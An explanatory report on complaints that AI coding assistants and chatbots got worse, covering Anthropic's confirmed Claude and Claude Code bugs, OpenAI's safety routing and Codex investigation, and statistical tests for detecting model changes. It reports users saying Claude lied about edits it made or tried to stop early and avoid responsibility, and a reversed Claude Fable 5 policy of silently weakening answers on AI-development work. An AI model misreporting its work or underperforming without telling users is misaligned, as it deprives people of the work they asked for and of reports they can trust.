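From late August 2025, developers complained on Reddit, X and YouTube that Claude had become worse at programming. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025) quotes a Reddit user who found it "significantly dumber". Others wrote that it lied about the changes it had made to their code. Some users suspected Anthropic of deliberately throttling the model, and others guessed that the company had switched to a quantized version, which stores the weights less precisely and is cheaper to run. Skeptics blamed long conversations and the growing complexity of users' programs.

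On September 9, Anthropic confirmed two bugs on its status page and said it had fixed both. One had affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5, and more requests from August 29 to September 4. The other had affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. The second bug appeared and the first grew worse in the same week that complaints became common. Anthropic was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1, its most powerful model.

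The full technical account on September 17 listed three bugs. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the first sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on August 31. The second was the server misconfiguration that corrupted answers, including those of Opus 4.1 from August 25 to 28. The third was a fault in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. It disrupted the step that picks the most likely next word fragments and affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

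At least some of the people complaining about Opus 4.1 were therefore right, although a reader who took the September 9 notice as a complete list would have dismissed their complaints.

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and each bug produced different symptoms at different rates. Even a single bug could divide users. If the misrouting struck requests at random, someone who sent ten requests in the worst hour had a chance of

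$$1 - 0.84^{10} \approx 0.83$$

of having at least one go wrong, and 17% of such users would have noticed nothing. If it kept hitting the same users, fewer people would have seen the fault, but their experience would have been much worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that internal checks did not catch the bugs right away and that the company identified them only after numerous user reports.

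Anthropic also stated in its status notice that "we never intentionally degrade model quality as a result of demand or other factors". Outsiders cannot verify a statement about intentions, but the confirmed bugs explain most of the reported decline without deliberate throttling. The denial still doesn't rule out a deliberate change that the company expects to do little harm, and Anthropic made such a change six months later.

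### Three faults in Claude Code

Users of Claude Code began complaining in March 2026. On April 23 Anthropic traced the reports to three changes in Claude Code and two related products, Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK. It said the API was unaffected.

The first change was to the effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. More reasoning generally gives better answers, but it takes longer and uses more of a subscriber's allowance. In February Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with effort set to high, and some users found that the model reasoned for so long that the program seemed to freeze. In the company's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less intelligent. Anthropic made medium the default on March 4 and explained the change in a message inside the program. After users complained, it added more notices about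 how to raise the setting, but most users left it at medium. Anthropic made high the default again on April 7.

The second change contained the bug that made Claude forgetful in sessions left idle. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. To avoid processing the whole conversation again at every turn, Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy, called a cache, and delete it after a period of inactivity. On March 26 the company introduced a shortcut for sessions that had been idle for more than an hour:

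1. The user returns, and the servers have to process the whole conversation again because the cached copy is gone.
2. Claude Code removes the old reasoning once, which leaves less to process.
3. From then on, it keeps all new reasoning as before.

The third step failed. Claude Code kept removing all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the model lost even its reasoning from the current turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had done things, and made odd choices of tools. The repeated removals also stopped the servers from reusing the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected, so two complaints that seemed unrelated probably had the same cause. The company fixed the bug on April 10.

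The third change was a system prompt instruction added because Opus 4.7, released on April 16, tended to be wordy. Anthropic told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt and measured the effect with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

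That 3% comes from one evaluation of one change. Anthropic published no comparable figure for the lower effort or the caching bug, so the 3% doesn't measure Claude Code's overall decline. The outside figures don't establish its size either. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, put the drop in Claude's code quality at 47%, but gives few details of how his team measured it. Nolan also cites tests in which Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of tasks, against 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. Those figures barely differ, and because they compare different models, they can't show that Claude Code got worse in March.

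### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic's tests showed a small loss from medium effort, but the company misjudged whether users would accept it in return for speed.

The caching bug, which appeared only in resumed sessions, was much harder to find. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from employees. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. The company needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Afterwards, it asked two of its models to review the faulty code. Given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

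The length limit passed testing because the original evaluations were too narrow. Anthropic promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, release risky changes gradually, and have more employees use exactly the same version as customers.

The faults also overlapped. Each affected a different share of use over a different period, and Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the reports from normal variation in user feedback. Commenting on the company's account, Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" but that the models were not to blame. Other coding tools seem to have similar trouble. Vaughan's *Don't Blame the LLM* (2026) summarizes a July 2026 study by Ben Sghaier, Li, Adams and Hassan that traced changes in coding agents' quality more to the harness than to the model.

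### An audit of 6,852 sessions

The most detailed complaint came three weeks before Anthropic's explanation. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed it on April 2, according to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. She posted it under the username StellarAccident on GitHub, where Anthropic collects bug reports for Claude Code. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that people identified her because she had linked to the account on LinkedIn.

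The analysis seems to have come from another developer. benvanik (2026) had Claude analyze his logs and write up the result in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. The logs ran from January 30 to April 1 and contained 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as reading a file or running a command. The table gives some of the measures.

| Measure | Jan 30–Feb 12 | Feb 13–Mar 7 | Mar 8–23 |
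|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The logs are much better evidence than a recollection that Claude used to be smarter, because they recorded each action when it happened. A model that edits a file without reading it is also more likely to break something, so the measures are relevant to the quality of its work.

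One of the most quoted figures is weaker evidence. A small program that detected Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility fired 173 times in the 17 days after March 8 and never before. But the developer wrote the program in response to such incidents, adding each phrase it matched after Claude had used it, so the earlier count of zero isn't a fair baseline.

The audit also estimated how much Claude reasoned after the text of its reasoning disappeared from the logs. The text was missing from 1.5% of reasoning blocks on March 5 and from all of them by March 12. Each block still had a signature, a string of characters. McCanna's *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* explains that the signature contains the reasoning in encrypted form. In 7,146 blocks that had both text and a signature, their lengths had a correlation of 0.971, where 1 would be a perfect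 straight-line relationship. From the signature lengths, the audit estimated that the typical block shrank from about 2,200 characters of reasoning in early February to 720 in late February and 600 after March 12.

The method is reasonable, but its estimates don't give the true length of the reasoning because the readable text was only a summary. Estimates for the period after the text disappeared also assume that the relationship stayed the same, which might not be true. The largest fall doesn't depend on that assumption because it came in February, when every block still had its text.

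A bigger problem is that all the data came from one developer whose work was changing. He ran one to three sessions at a time in February, then between five and ten or more in early March, across ten projects. Someone supervising ten agents on unfamiliar code may interrupt them more often even if the model is the same. The baseline is also thin, because most of his January logs were gone. The audit's percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the first period and 14,900 in the last. The number of files read per edit fell most sharply between the first two weeks, from 21.8 to 6.3. The audit counts both weeks as part of the good period, so this measure can evidently change a lot for reasons unrelated to the reported decline.

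The audit lists 5,608 prompts from the developer in February but only 1,498 requests to the model, even though a prompt normally takes at least one request. The February request logs are therefore probably incomplete, so the audit's claim that requests rose 80-fold in March, partly because Claude kept making mistakes, is unreliable.

### The claim that Anthropic rationed reasoning

Many users believed that Claude reasoned less when Anthropic's servers were busy. The audit tested this by comparing signature lengths at different hours of the day. Before March 8, the hour with the longest typical signature had 2.6 times the length of the shortest. Afterwards the ratio was

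$$\frac{8{,}680}{988} \approx 8.8,$$

and the audit took the wider range as a sign that Anthropic was adjusting reasoning to the load.

The higher figure comes from the hour beginning at 1 a.m. Pacific time, for which the logs contain only 13 blocks of reasoning. The next highest, at 6 a.m., has 50, while every other listed hour has at least 278. Without those two hours, the ratio is

$$\frac{2{,}616}{988} \approx 2.6,$$

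the same as before. Signatures after March 8 were also longer during working hours than in the evening and at night, which is the opposite of what many users suspected. The audit responds by pointing to short signatures at 5 p.m. and 7 p.m., when it supposes that home internet use is high. But it has no data on how busy Anthropic's servers were, and the developer may have been doing different work at those hours.

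The audit gives fairly good evidence that Claude reasoned less in this developer's sessions from February onward, but almost no evidence that server load determined how much it reasoned.

### Boris Cherny's reply

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on GitHub and copied his reply to Hacker News, a forum for programmers, under the name bcherny. He wrote that removing the reasoning text was "a UI-only change", meaning that it didn't affect how much the model reasoned. It saved time because Anthropic no longer had to produce readable summaries, and users could switch them back on. Cherny suggested that Claude, when it analyzed the logs, might have mistaken missing text for missing reasoning. That is a good objection to drawing conclusions from the blank blocks, but it doesn't explain the February fall, when the text was still there.

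Cherny pointed to two other changes to explain the decline reported in February. On February 9, Anthropic had made adaptive thinking the default for Opus 4.6, so the model decided how long to reason instead of having a fixed budget. The other change was the move to medium effort, which he dated to March 3, a day earlier than Anthropic's later account. Each change could only have affected the model's behavior from its date onward.

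| Change | Dates | What it could explain in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive thinking by default | From February 9 | The decline from mid-February onward |
| Medium effort by default | March 4 to April 7 | Part of the decline in March |
| Reasoning text hidden | Introduced March 5–12 | The missing text |
| Caching bug | March 26 to April 10 | At most the last week |
| Length limit | April 16 to 20 | Nothing, because the logs end on April 1 |

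Only adaptive thinking came early enough to explain the start of the decline, and it isn't among the three causes that Anthropic later confirmed. The audit's author replied that his results were just as bad with adaptive thinking switched off and effort at its maximum. If so, neither of Cherny's explanations would be enough to account for the decline. But the audit doesn't separate sessions by setting, so nobody else can check this. He also wrote that Claude had been reasoning at about a tenth of its former depth, but the figure in his audit was roughly a quarter.

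A few hours later Cherny gave some support to the complaints. A user had sent him the identifiers of several bad sessions, and he said he had read five transcripts. Every request had used high effort, which ruled out the lowered default as the cause. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny thought adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning, and recommended turning it off while the company investigated. One person said this made a huge difference, but the user who had supplied the sessions tried it and still got poor results.

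Five sessions that a user picked because they went wrong can't show how common the problem was. Cherny also did not say how many correct answers involved no reasoning, though answering without reasoning would be normal for easy steps.

### What Anthropic's account left open

Anthropic confirmed three faults, along with their dates and the models they affected. It did not explain why one developer's logs showed shorter reasoning in February. Adaptive thinking, a change in his work or both could be responsible.

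Some complaints came from people who weren't using Claude Code. Two people who replied to bcherny reported the same decline in Claude models through other programming tools, including GitHub's Copilot. If Anthropic is right that the API was unaffected, none of the three faults can explain these complaints. Chance, rising expectations or an undisclosed fault might explain them. InfoQ (2026) adds that Reddit users had noticed Claude Code handing some tasks to the cheaper Haiku model, which Anthropic did not discuss in its account.

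The company's motives also remain in dispute. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), Anthropic denied lowering the default effort because it was short of computing power or to free up capacity for Mythos, its more powerful new model. A week later, Nolan reports, it told Fortune that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure but that the faults in Claude Code had specific technical causes. All three changes were meant to save time or tokens, and using fewer tokens also saves computing power. Outsiders can't tell how much that saving influenced the decisions.

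Users also disagreed with Anthropic about how open it had been. In mid-April, Fortune (2026) described the lower effort as a change the company had made quietly, although Claude Code had shown users a message about it. The message did not ensure that people knew why their results had become worse. One person on Hacker News missed it and lost about a day's work before finding the setting. Many users were angrier about the company's early replies, which, according to Nolan, had implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame.

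### ChatGPT's routing of sensitive conversations

A deliberate change can produce the same complaints as a bug. This happened in September 2025, when OpenAI routed sensitive messages to a different model. According to lex-au's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, the first public investigation of the routing dates to September 27, and OpenAI's Nick Turley explained it the next day.

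OpenAI had announced a similar change on September 2 in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). The company said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those in which a user shows signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Turley's statement covered "sensitive and emotional topics", a much wider category, as The Decoder noted. Users had also found the name of a model that the announcement did not mention, gpt-5-chat-safety.

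The switching was OpenAI's choice, and the company had partly disclosed it. A careful reader of the September 2 post could have expected some switching, but could not have known when it would start or how many ordinary conversations it would affect. Users were right that ChatGPT was replacing the model they had selected, but they had much weaker evidence for the popular theory that OpenAI did this to save money.

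That theory appears in Diana (2025), *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. Diana reported that GPT-4o's fiction had lost its emotional depth since about October 9, and scored the change as a drop from 14 out of 14 to 4. She chose the criteria and graded the passages herself, and posted only a short excerpt from each period. Other participants blamed routing. One argued that cost had to be the reason because GPT-5 was cheaper, but another pointed out that you can't tell from prices what a model costs to run.

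Anyone with this complaint could check for routing by looking for a label on the answer. A participant in Diana's thread quoted an OpenAI help page, which says that a note such as "Used GPT-5" is the reliable record of which model answered, and that a model's own statements about its identity can be wrong. This conflicts with Turley's statement, reproduced by Willison, that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. Another participant said that the mobile app didn't show the label and that the desktop site hid it behind a small information icon. Some users did see it. *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o* describes repeated answers labeled "GPT-5 used" and raises the possibility that the label itself was wrong.

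### Complaints about Codex

The complaints about OpenAI's Codex in autumn 2025 described many different problems. In the OpenAI forum thread *Codex is rapidly degrading*, one person wrote that Codex kept hanging and asked whether there was an outage, while another found it almost unusable for even the smallest tasks.

OpenAI had seen no sign of a decline in its own use or its main product statistics, but it assigned a team to investigate full-time for a week. Tibo described the results on October 31. All employees switched to the same setup as customers, and engineers removed more than 60 optional settings that could have caused differences. They also improved the feedback tool so they could trace a bad conversation to the machine that produced it.

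The team found several small problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI stopped using it. When an edit failed, Codex sometimes deleted the file and tried to create it again, which could go wrong if interrupted. A bug in the sampling software made the model switch languages mid-answer, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Compaction, which condenses a long conversation, probably affected more people. Codex performed worse after each compaction, and a growing share of sessions used the feature.

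The investigators also ruled out some causes. Changes to the prompts over the previous two months had not reduced quality in their tests, and neither had web search. They found two extra line breaks in the text sent to the model but concluded that they made no difference. Some users said Codex had become slower, although average response times had improved. In the sessions these users submitted, the model sometimes retried a task with longer and longer time limits, which could slow an individual job without affecting the average much. Users were also connecting more outside tools to Codex, and OpenAI advised them to keep their setups simple.

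The Codex complaints had several causes, including bugs, known features and changes in how people worked. OpenAI did not find that it had knowingly reduced quality, but its investigation missed at least one fault. Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine* traces that fault to a security change that first reached users on October 1. Programs that Codex started could receive different environment variables (settings that tell software where to find things) from those in the user's terminal. The fault produced no obvious error message, and Fitch explains that it appeared only in released versions and on certain computers. He reported it with a cause and a test on January 8, 2026, and a fix followed the next day.

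OpenAI's October tests had covered the affected versions without revealing the problem. But Fitch's discovery doesn't explain all the complaints, which began to increase around September 15, two weeks before the faulty version came out. Fitch also doesn't establish how many users that version affected.

### Claude Fable 5's visible and hidden limits

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with two kinds of safeguard that could give users a weaker answer than they expected. The first, which Anthropic announced at launch, had the older Opus 4.8 answer requests that an automated check flagged in certain areas, such as cybersecurity. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and that the check would sometimes flag harmless requests.

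Users soon posted examples. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* said the checks seemed "quite sensitive". The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* recounts a report that Mike Famulare, a disease researcher, got a fallback in almost every Claude Code session, even when he typed only "hello!" This is consistent with Anthropic's average, because if 3% of users had a fallback in every session and everyone else had none, the overall rate would be about 3%.

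According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks examine everything the model reads, including its memory, so text that the user didn't type can trigger one. This may explain the greeting, but nobody has confirmed that it happened to Famulare. In September, Anthropic said its new Fable 5.1 model would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). That suggests the early complaints about harmless requests had some basis.

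These fallbacks were deliberate and disclosed, and Claude now shows a notice and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. But the menu stays on the Opus model for the rest of the conversation, so someone who overlooks the notice could still report that Fable suddenly got worse.

The second kind of safeguard applied to work on building advanced AI models. Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic revealed this in the model's 319-page system card, a document about its abilities and risks, which said that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that AI researchers objected within hours and that some accused the company of "secret sabotage".

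Anthropic had disclosed the policy in the system card, which is how people found out about it. They would probably not have discovered the policy from Fable's behavior, because Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and a user who got a weakened answer could not have distinguished it from an ordinary mistake.

The company reversed the policy the day after the launch and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". It told Fortune (2026) that users would now see when flagged requests of this kind went to Opus 4.8, and that programmers using the API would receive a reason. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists a June 11 correction stating that an earlier version had described the original safeguards. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives while it adjusted the checks.

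## Testing from outside whether a model has changed

Outsiders can often establish that a product's behavior has changed even if the developer says nothing. They need records from before the change, because an announcement can alter people's impressions even when the product is the same. In a Hacker News thread copied on the site frontpage, someone who runs a consumer product built on a language model said they had announced several changes before the changes went live, and that users immediately praised the return of the "missing" performance.

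### Setting up the test

A before-and-after test has six steps:

1. Choose the prompts, the scoring rule, the number of runs and the comparison to make before looking at any results.
2. Write down everything that could affect an answer, including the product, model name, system prompt, memory, tools and reasoning effort.
3. Run each prompt several times in new chats and save the full answers with their dates. This is the baseline.
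4. Repeat the baseline a few days later, when there is no reason to suspect a change, to see how much the results vary anyway.
5. After the suspected change, run the same prompts the same number of times under the same settings.
6. Mix the old and new answers together, score them without knowing which are which, and compare.

Saving full answers lets the tester correct a bad scoring rule later. Chen, Zaharia and Zou could rescore GPT-4's code without the added punctuation because they had saved the code.

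A tester who has no baseline should rerun every prompt from some past period, including those that failed. People tend to save the chats that went well, so rerunning only saved prompts can make an unchanged chatbot look worse. Suppose a chatbot succeeds 80% of the time on each of 20 prompts, and all 20 saved answers happen to be good. If the chatbot hasn't changed, it will get about 16 right the second time, which looks like a fall from 100% to 80%.

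A model's name doesn't reliably identify what the tester used. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) describe how DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" in its API for 19 months while moving it through ten documented releases. A name that includes a date is more reliable, but the company can still change how it runs the model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) calls it "version drift" when a provider changes how it delivers the same model, and "product drift" when it replaces the model. A before-and-after test can detect either change, but usually can't show which one occurred.

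### How many trials are enough

Suppose a chatbot used to get a fraction $p_1$ of tasks right and now gets $p_2$. If the trials on the two dates are independent, the number needed on each date is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so an unchanged chatbot will trigger a false alarm in one comparison out of 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test will detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. The last column of the table shows how long a person would need to collect that many trials by giving the chatbot 20 suitable tasks a day.

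| Fall in the success rate | Trials needed on each date | Days at 20 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 80 | 4 |
| 80% to 70% | 290 | 15 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 | 55 |
| 80% to 77% | 2,900 | 145 |

A single user can notice the first of these falls, because the chatbot's failures rise from four a day to eight. A fall to 77% raises them only from 4.0 a day to 4.6. To detect that, the user would need almost five months of records from both before and after the change, and the developer would probably have changed something else by then. A user who reports such a small decline may be right, but their own experience is very weak evidence for it.

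Faults that affect only some requests are also hard to detect. In the worst hour of August 2025, Anthropic's servers misrouted 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. If misrouting had cut the success rate on those requests from 80% to 50%, the overall rate would have fallen only to about 75%. A tester would have needed about 1,200 trials to detect that drop, compared with 36 if every request had been misrouted.

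Using the same prompts on both dates can reduce the number of trials. Some prompts are easy and others hard, and if the tester uses different prompts each time, one set may be harder by chance. With paired prompts, only those whose result changes affect the comparison. Suppose 5% of prompts go from success to failure and 2% go from failure to success, a net fall of three points. The number of prompts needed is then about

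$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.05 + 0.02 - 0.03^2)}{0.03^2} \approx 600,$$

instead of 2,900. The saving depends on how consistent the chatbot is. If its result on a prompt one day gave no clue to its result on the next, about 34% of prompts would switch, and pairing would save nothing.

Repeating a few prompts is an easy way to reach 80 trials, but the result applies only to those prompts. Running twenty spreadsheet prompts four times each can't show that a chatbot got worse at writing.

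### Comparing the answers themselves

A scored test can miss a change that doesn't affect the score. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) instead uses a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution, meaning the same possible answers in the same proportions.

The tester collects answers to the same prompts from two sources, such as last month's chatbot and this month's. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same character. If nothing has changed, an old answer should resemble a new one about as much as two old answers resemble each other. The test measures the departure from this with

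$$D = \bar{k}_{\text{old,old}} + \bar{k}_{\text{new,new}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{old,new}},$$

where each $\bar{k}$ is the average similarity of pairs of answers to the same prompt. As an invented example, suppose two old answers match at 30% of positions, two new ones at 34%, and an old and a new one at 26%. Then $D = 0.30 + 0.34 - 0.52 = 0.12$. To see whether chance could explain this, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two random groups and recalculate $D$, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value as high as 0.12, the two sources probably differ.

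Gao and her coauthors first tried the test on open models they had altered themselves, mainly by storing the weights less precisely or adding a hidden watermark to the text. They used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia. With 10 answers per prompt, the median power was 77.4%. The test also detected a small amount of further training more than half the time, even when that training used only computer code. This is useful to outsiders, who rarely know which subjects an update was meant to affect.

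They then tested 31 endpoints, each a particular model as served by a particular company. All were versions of Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download. Eleven gave a different distribution of answers from the weights Meta had published, and no audit cost more than $1. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, while Together AI's passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI.

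These audits used Meta's published weights as a fixed standard. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has the weights of ChatGPT or Claude, so a tester has to use answers they collected from the model earlier as the reference. The test can then show that something has changed since those answers were collected, but not that they came from the model the company advertised. Without the weights, a tester also can't run the rank-based uniformity test, which, as *DiFR* (2025) summarizes it, compares each answer from the API with typically 100 from a copy of the model on the tester's own machine.

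### Cheaper tests from 2025 and 2026

Before a model produces a word fragment, it calculates a probability for every possible one. Some APIs return the highest few probabilities with the answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the prompt "x", asked for one fragment in reply, and recorded the logarithms of the returned probabilities. These vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, partly because servers process each request in a batch with other users' requests, so the test compares averages over many requests.

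This method could detect a single step of further training on a set of slightly altered open models. It scored 0.915 overall, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.878 for a test of 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. But only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, returned the probabilities the method needs.

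*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model from its answers alone. The method sets the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, to zero. The model should then always choose the most probable next fragment of text, but on some prompts the top two are so close that tiny differences in the servers' calculations decide which one appears. A small change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two answers stops appearing.

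To find such prompts, the researchers sent thousands of very short ones three times each and kept any that produced more than one answer. They recorded 50 answers to each as a baseline, and later sent five of the prompts three times each to check for a change. A single prompt would be a poor test because, if two answers are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time. The chance that this happens on all five prompts is $(1/4)^5$, or about one in 1,000.

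The newest method is to ask the model to make arbitrary choices, such as picking a letter, number or color from a list. Models have marked preferences, which differ from one model to another. For example, a model might pick the number 7 in 45 of 50 attempts in May and in 30 of 50 in June. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in 2,000 comparisons. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five such questions 50 times each to check whether companies that resell access to models were substituting cheaper ones. They tried every pairing of 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. For the four models they examined most closely, the test reached the right decision more than 99.5% of the time. They did not measure how well it detects a minor update to a model, which is harder than telling two different models apart.

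| Test | What the tester needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | Text answers and an answer key | $332 a year |
| Model Equality Testing | Text answers from both versions | $146 a year, or under $1 per audit |
| Rank-based uniformity | A copy of the original model | Depends on the hardware |
| Word probabilities | An API that returns them | $0.14 a year |
| Nearly tied prompts | Text answers at temperature zero | $2.20 a year |
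| Arbitrary choices | Text answers and a stored baseline | $0.003 to $0.048 per check, after $0.06 to $0.96 for the baseline |

The yearly figures are for hourly checks at the prices of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model.

Both methods from Chauvin and colleagues found apparent changes in commercial services. Tracking word probabilities on 189 endpoints for more than four months turned up 37 apparent changes, none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius AI, said it made changes regularly. The method based on nearly tied prompts flagged 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. A public changelog directly confirmed that one of the 8 had changed, because Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model. The other changes may well be real, but outsiders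 don't know what happened. The 53 endpoints were also cheap, averaging $1.20 per million tokens of output, compared with $10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

### Differences that are not declines

More sensitive tests also detect more harmless changes. One of the 37 apparent changes was probably superficial. The pieces of text the model returned had changed, but their probabilities had not, which suggests that the company had only altered how its software converts numbers into text.

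Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between how much two sets of answers to programming problems differed and how much their accuracy differed. The first accounted for about 39% of the variation in the second ($R^2 = 0.39$). In some cases, two versions gave very different answers but were both nearly always wrong.

A test can also flag a model when only its instructions have changed. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and changed its settings in 26 ways. Their test flagged GPT-6 Sol every time after the largest changes, such as giving the model a persona or a long irrelevant text to read first. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of checks after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt. A flag from this test is therefore poor evidence that a company has secretly swapped models.

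Even a lower score may not mean a worse product. One participant in the Hacker News thread suggested that Anthropic might first have tuned Claude Code's instructions too closely to a benchmark, then changed them to suit real users. In that case, the benchmark score would fall even though the tool had improved. To show that a product has got worse, a tester needs a score that reflects what users want and a before-and-after comparison large enough to detect a drop.

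### Public trackers

Some outsiders run benchmarks every day and publish the results. MarginLab gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day from the SWE-Bench-Pro benchmark. According to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, MarginLab started the project in response to Anthropic's account of the faults in Claude in 2025 and is not affiliated with any developer of leading models. MarginLab uses the latest public release of Claude Code, so it tests the program that customers use.

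The tracker's published uncertainty is large. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists the change needed for statistical significance at three sample sizes. If performance truly fell by exactly that much, the tracker would detect it only about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the measured fall as to enlarge it. The last column shows the estimated fall that the tracker would detect four times out of five.

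| Period | Tasks | Significant change | Fall it would usually catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 50 | 13.8 points | 20 points |
| One week | 350 | 4.8 points | 7 points |
| Four weeks | 1,400 | 2.3 points | 3.3 points |

The daily score is nearly useless except for detecting a disaster. Daily comparisons at the 5% significance level would also produce about 18 false alarms a year, even if nothing changed.

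Around the end of January 2026, the tracker showed a significant drop of about 4% over the previous month. That is harder to dismiss as chance than a single bad day, but it didn't show what had changed. A co-author of SWE-bench, a related benchmark, replied in the Hacker News thread that much of the movement could come from the small sample, and that even overloaded servers could affect the score. They recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Five runs would lower the threshold for a single day to about 2.5 points, but would require 30 times as many tasks. Chauvin and colleagues report that a similar project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

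In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Dylan Brown plots each tool's daily SWE-Bench-Pro results like a share price, with a 90% confidence interval for each day. Even if a tool never changes, its true success rate will fall outside the interval on about one day in ten, or nine or ten days out of 95. The chart also draws attention to day-to-day differences, which are mostly noise at this scale.

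The Claude Code faults of spring 2026 show what a tracker like MarginLab's could miss. The limit on answer length lasted four days, in which the tracker would run about 200 tasks. That is far too few to reveal a three-point drop in score, which is what one of Anthropic's own evaluations measured. A benchmark that works through each task without a break would never have triggered the caching bug. The tracker had the best chance of detecting the lower default effort, because it lasted almost five weeks. But Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 only the month before that change, so the tracker had at most a few weeks of earlier results for comparison. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made it possible to find the faults, and does not mention any outside tracker.

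### The gap between the API and the app

Someone who tested Claude every hour that spring by sending their own fixed requests through the API would have found none of these three faults. Claude Code uses the same API as outside programmers, and the faults were in the requests it sent. The test results would have been correct for the API, but anyone who used them to dismiss complaints about Claude Code would have been wrong.

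Testing the API alongside the app still helps narrow down the cause of a decline. If only the app's score falls, the likely causes are the system prompt, the harness or the routing. If both scores fall together, the cause is more likely to be the model or the servers.

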